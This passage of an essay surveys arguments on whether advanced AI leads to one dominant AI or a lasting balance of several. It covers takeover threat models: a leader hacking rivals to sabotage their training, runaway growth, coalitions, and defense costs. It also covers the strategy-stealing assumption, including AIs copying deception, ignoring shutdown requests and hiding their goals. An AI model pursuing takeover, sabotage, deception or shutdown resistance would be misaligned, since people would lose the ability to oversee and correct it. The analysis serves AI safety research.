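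More rivals also make an attack less attractive. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of disabling any one rival. If ten rivals have unrelated defenses, its chance of disabling them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten share the same software flaw, a single method might work on all of them, which would bring the chance back to about 90%.

Building AIs in different ways can make them harder to disable, even if they have the same goals and behave the same way. Ten AIs that all aim to make paperclips but are built in ten different ways would be harder to disable than ten AIs with unrelated goals and identical software. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein agree that differences among AIs could make it harder for one to disable the rest, but they warn that such differences could also make it harder to find one method that gives all the AIs safe goals.

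Their model leaves out bargaining. They argue that a weaker AI gains little by handing over resources if the leader can take them and attack later anyway. They grant that the leader might keep its word if there is enough to gain from trade, which would help the balance survive. The model also treats a finished defense as permanent. Real software needs new repairs as people find new flaws, so a rival that survives the first attack may not stay safe for long.

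### Growing past the others without fighting

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could come to produce almost everything without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But once AI can do most work, a country could use its output to make more AI workers, which would produce more output, so its growth rate could keep rising. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

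Forethought illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. A country that follows this equation grows faster the larger it is. The same equation can describe two AIs that start with outputs of 2 and 1:

| kt | Larger AI's output | Smaller AI's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
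| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger AI's output becomes infinite when kt reaches 0.5, so the equation can hold only for a limited time. If it stops holding at kt = 0.25, the larger AI ends up three times as big as its rival. If it holds until kt = 0.49, the larger AI ends up 51 times as big. Anyone using this model therefore has to specify what stops the growth and when.

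Trade changes the result, because an AI of size 2 falls behind three AIs of size 1 if they trade without it so freely that they grow as a single economy of size 3. At kt = 0.3, the outsider's output is 5 and the group's is 30. Forethought therefore puts the threshold for outgrowing the others at half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take it past half, and notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

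A group that passes the threshold may not stay together. Among 100 equal members, 51 could leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Seven such splits would reduce the 100 to two. Members who foresee this might refuse to begin, though Forethought thinks a shared ideology or enforceable promises could reassure them.

The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that rivals can copy the leader. A leader has to discover each new technology, while its rivals only have to learn how it works. They can rent the leader's AI and train their own models on its answers, or buy its chips and robots and take them apart. To prevent this, the leader would have to turn down profitable sales, which competing companies are unlikely to do on their own. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined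 and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a single company is less likely to succeed, but still finds this "strikingly plausible".

A country could also outgrow the others by claiming new resources, such as solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the energy that misses Earth could dominate without taking anything from its neighbors. Forethought is unsure whether a moderate lead on Earth would be enough to claim nearly all of that energy.

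### Why several powers might last

In January 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a world with several powerful AIs is more likely than one dominated by a single AI, though he held this view only weakly. His main test is whether an AI that improves itself can double its capability in much less time than its lead over its rivals, and he doubts that it can. Training a new model takes three to six months, so a leader three months ahead is at most one generation ahead. Building chip factories and power plants takes even longer.

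He also expects each improvement to bring less than the last, since developers already need more and more computing power for the same gain. Suppose that successive rounds of self-improvement raise capability by 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, and that the leader is three rounds ahead. After its first three rounds, it is 2.1 times as capable as a rival that hasn't started. Three rounds later, it is still three rounds ahead but only 1.1 times as capable as the rival. A leader that wanted to attack would therefore have reason to do it early, when its advantage is largest.

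Millidge considers ways for the leader to use its advantage within a few months. He thinks the fastest would be to break into rivals' computers and sabotage their training, and that winning elections or buying up all the computing power would probably take too long. He bases many of these estimates on how AI companies work today, and says they could be wrong if AIs learn to improve themselves without training a new model each time.

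His other argument concerns coalitions. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, larger empires grow faster, which should eventually let one player crush the rest, but human players often prevent this by uniting against whoever is ahead. Similarly, a leading AI might be able to defeat any one rival but not several at once. Millidge admits that coalitions work better in these games than they did in history, since players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas historical states communicated slowly and had other aims.

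A coalition also has to form in time. Suppose the leader has a strength of 3 and four rivals have 1 each, so the rivals are stronger together. If the leader's strength doubles every month, the rivals' doubles every two months, and they spend two months negotiating, they will have 8 against the leader's 12. Anyone relying on this kind of balance should therefore check how quickly the rivals would notice a growing lead and could act together.

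Millidge sees dangers in a multipolar world. AIs that use resources to help people may lose ground to those that don't, because pursuing a goal early slows growth. AIs' values may also change as they learn from one another, and he expects most random changes to move those values away from what people want. But people would have more chances to learn from their mistakes, since the first badly designed AI wouldn't control everything that came after it.

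He also points out that better computer security makes it harder both for a hostile AI to take over and for a friendly AI to remove hostile rivals. Measures that protect people from one hostile AI can therefore help several hostile AIs survive.

### Whether the others can contain one hostile AI

Millidge compares hostile AIs to criminals, who exist in every society without usually destroying it. The comparison holds only if defending is cheap enough. Suppose hostile AIs hold a fraction h of all resources, and every unit they spend on attacks forces everyone else to spend c units on defense. The others can keep up if

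c < (1 − h) / h

If attackers hold 1% of resources, defenders can use up to 99 times as much as they do. If attackers hold 10%, defenders can use up to nine times as much, and at 50% the two sides are equal. The resources needed for defense can also vary with the kind of attack. A single software update may close a flaw on millions of computers, while protecting people from an engineered virus could mean vaccinating billions of them.

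Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a multipolar world would be safer for people than a singleton. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI takes over, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number of AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be on people's side. But if the other 90% were all hostile, then under the formula the friendly AIs could hold them off only if defense took less than a ninth of the resources that attack did. The argument therefore relies on friendly AIs finding allies among the others, or on most of the others having no reason to attack people. They have the first possibility in mind when they compare humanity to a small state in an international coalition. They also warn that long wars between AIs could kill people who weren't the target.

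Better AI helps both attackers and defenders, and it isn't obvious which side gains more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who argued that the balance can shift toward defense as both sides invest more. A simple model shows how this can happen. A program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately, each with the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes what it finds, and the attack works if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

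| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack works |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

As both sides improve, an attack's chance of working rises from 61% to 94%, then falls to 9%. A judge who saw only the rise might conclude that better AI always favors attackers. The fall depends on the defender keeping up. If the attacker finds 99% of the flaws and the defender only 90%, the attack works 65% of the time. A small lead can therefore matter a great deal even when defense has generally become easier.

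### Keeping up by copying the leader

Rivals can try to keep their share of power by copying the leader. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) is named for the idea that this works. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want.

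The name comes from an argument about games such as tic-tac-toe, where an extra mark is never a disadvantage. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

Suppose people control 99 of 100 equal shares of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls one. If the AI discovers a better way to grow, people can apply the same method to each of their 99 shares. On average, each share does as well as the AI's, so people still have 99%. But the assumption only compares groups of similar size. If two of three equal AIs combine against the third, they can defeat it even if it copies their methods perfectly, because it can't copy the advantage of being twice as large.

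Copying must also be fast. If capability doubles every month, a rival that always copies the leader's methods three months late has an eighth of the leader's capability, even if its copies are perfect.

Christiano explained in the comments that he meant the assumption as something to suppose for the sake of an argument, and he listed several ways in which it could fail:

- It may be easier to build AIs and institutions that pursue goals people can check. A company can see whether an AI raised sales more easily than whether it improved customers' lives.
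- Groups with simple goals may find it easier to cooperate.
- Some goals depend on people surviving and keeping their judgment, because people still have to decide how to use what they gain. A paperclip AI doesn't need them, so a war or a campaign of manipulation could hurt its opponents far more than it hurts the AI.
- In a world where people make decisions, a goal that is easy to argue for attracts more support.
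- An AI that doesn't care about a forest can threaten to burn it. An opponent who loves the forest can't make the same threat as convincingly.

People might also not try to keep up. Christiano worried that some people would hand their resources to an AI with bad goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Others may care less about the distant future than an AI does, so they may give up long-term influence for something they want now.

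Wei Dai raised a more basic objection, that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that their AIs could understand it for them, and that a person might only need to say something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai doubted that an AI could follow its owner's wishes closely enough to stay under control and still compete with an AI without that limit. If he is right, the AIs that people control most closely will be the slowest to copy the leader.

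### Whether balance makes AIs act alike

If the assumption holds, it seems that AIs with different final goals could all keep their shares, but only by adopting the leader's methods. They would keep their different goals but pursue them in similar ways, an uncomfortable result for anyone who values variety.

AIs can follow the same strategy and still take different actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to pick each move at random a third of the time. Two players who both do this will do equally well on average, but they will make the same move in only about a third of rounds. The differences in their moves aren't evidence of what either player wants to do with the winnings.

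The assumption also doesn't require the AIs to be exact copies. The paperclip AI could expand with solar power and the Riemann AI with nuclear power, and neither would fall behind if both methods worked equally well. Competition pushes them toward the same method only when one is clearly better. People may not mind that loss of variety if the better method is a more efficient solar panel, but if it is deceiving customers or ignoring shutdown requests, every AI that wants to keep its share has a reason to do the same. An AI whose final goal includes honesty would have to give up part of that goal to copy the deception, so the balance doesn't preserve its goals either.

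If AIs behave alike because they copy each other, a judge can again look at what each one does with resources it can't use to grow. For example, the judge could give each AI some computing power that it must use within the day and can't invest or trade. Different uses would be stronger evidence of different goals than matching uses would be of shared goals, because an AI may have reason to hide its goal.

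### Values that no powerful AI holds

Strategy-stealing can protect only those who have the means to compete. Carlsmith considers someone whose values none of the powerful AIs share. Suppose a paperclip AI, a staple AI and a thumbtack AI are perfectly matched in power and divide the universe between them. For a person who cares about human lives, a universe full of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks is no better than one full of paperclips alone.

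Carlsmith notes that many people expect a world with several powers to be better than a world with one, even for those who have no power. He is open to the idea but hasn't found a strong argument for it. Rivals might stop one another from pursuing their goals to extremes, but he struggles to think of a convincing example. AIs that constantly have to deal with one another might also produce something healthier than separate territories, as species in an ecosystem do. He thinks this possibility deserves more study, though it isn't clear why the result would suit someone whose values played no part in it.

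Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one shares a given person's values. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, a single ruling AI gives that person a 1% chance of getting everything. With 100 equal AIs, the chance that at least one shares the person's values is 63%, but each AI controls only 1% of the resources. The expected share is 1% in both cases, so having more AIs is no better for someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to go well. It is much better for someone who mainly wants people to survive and live well on one planet, if a small share is enough for that and the AI holding it can defend it.

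Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies from the AI's side. An AI that expects people to use the future in ways it considers worthless has more to gain from taking over. If it needed help from many other AIs, it would have to share the result with them, which would make the attempt less attractive. It would also have less reason to try if people had credibly promised to leave it some of what it wants.
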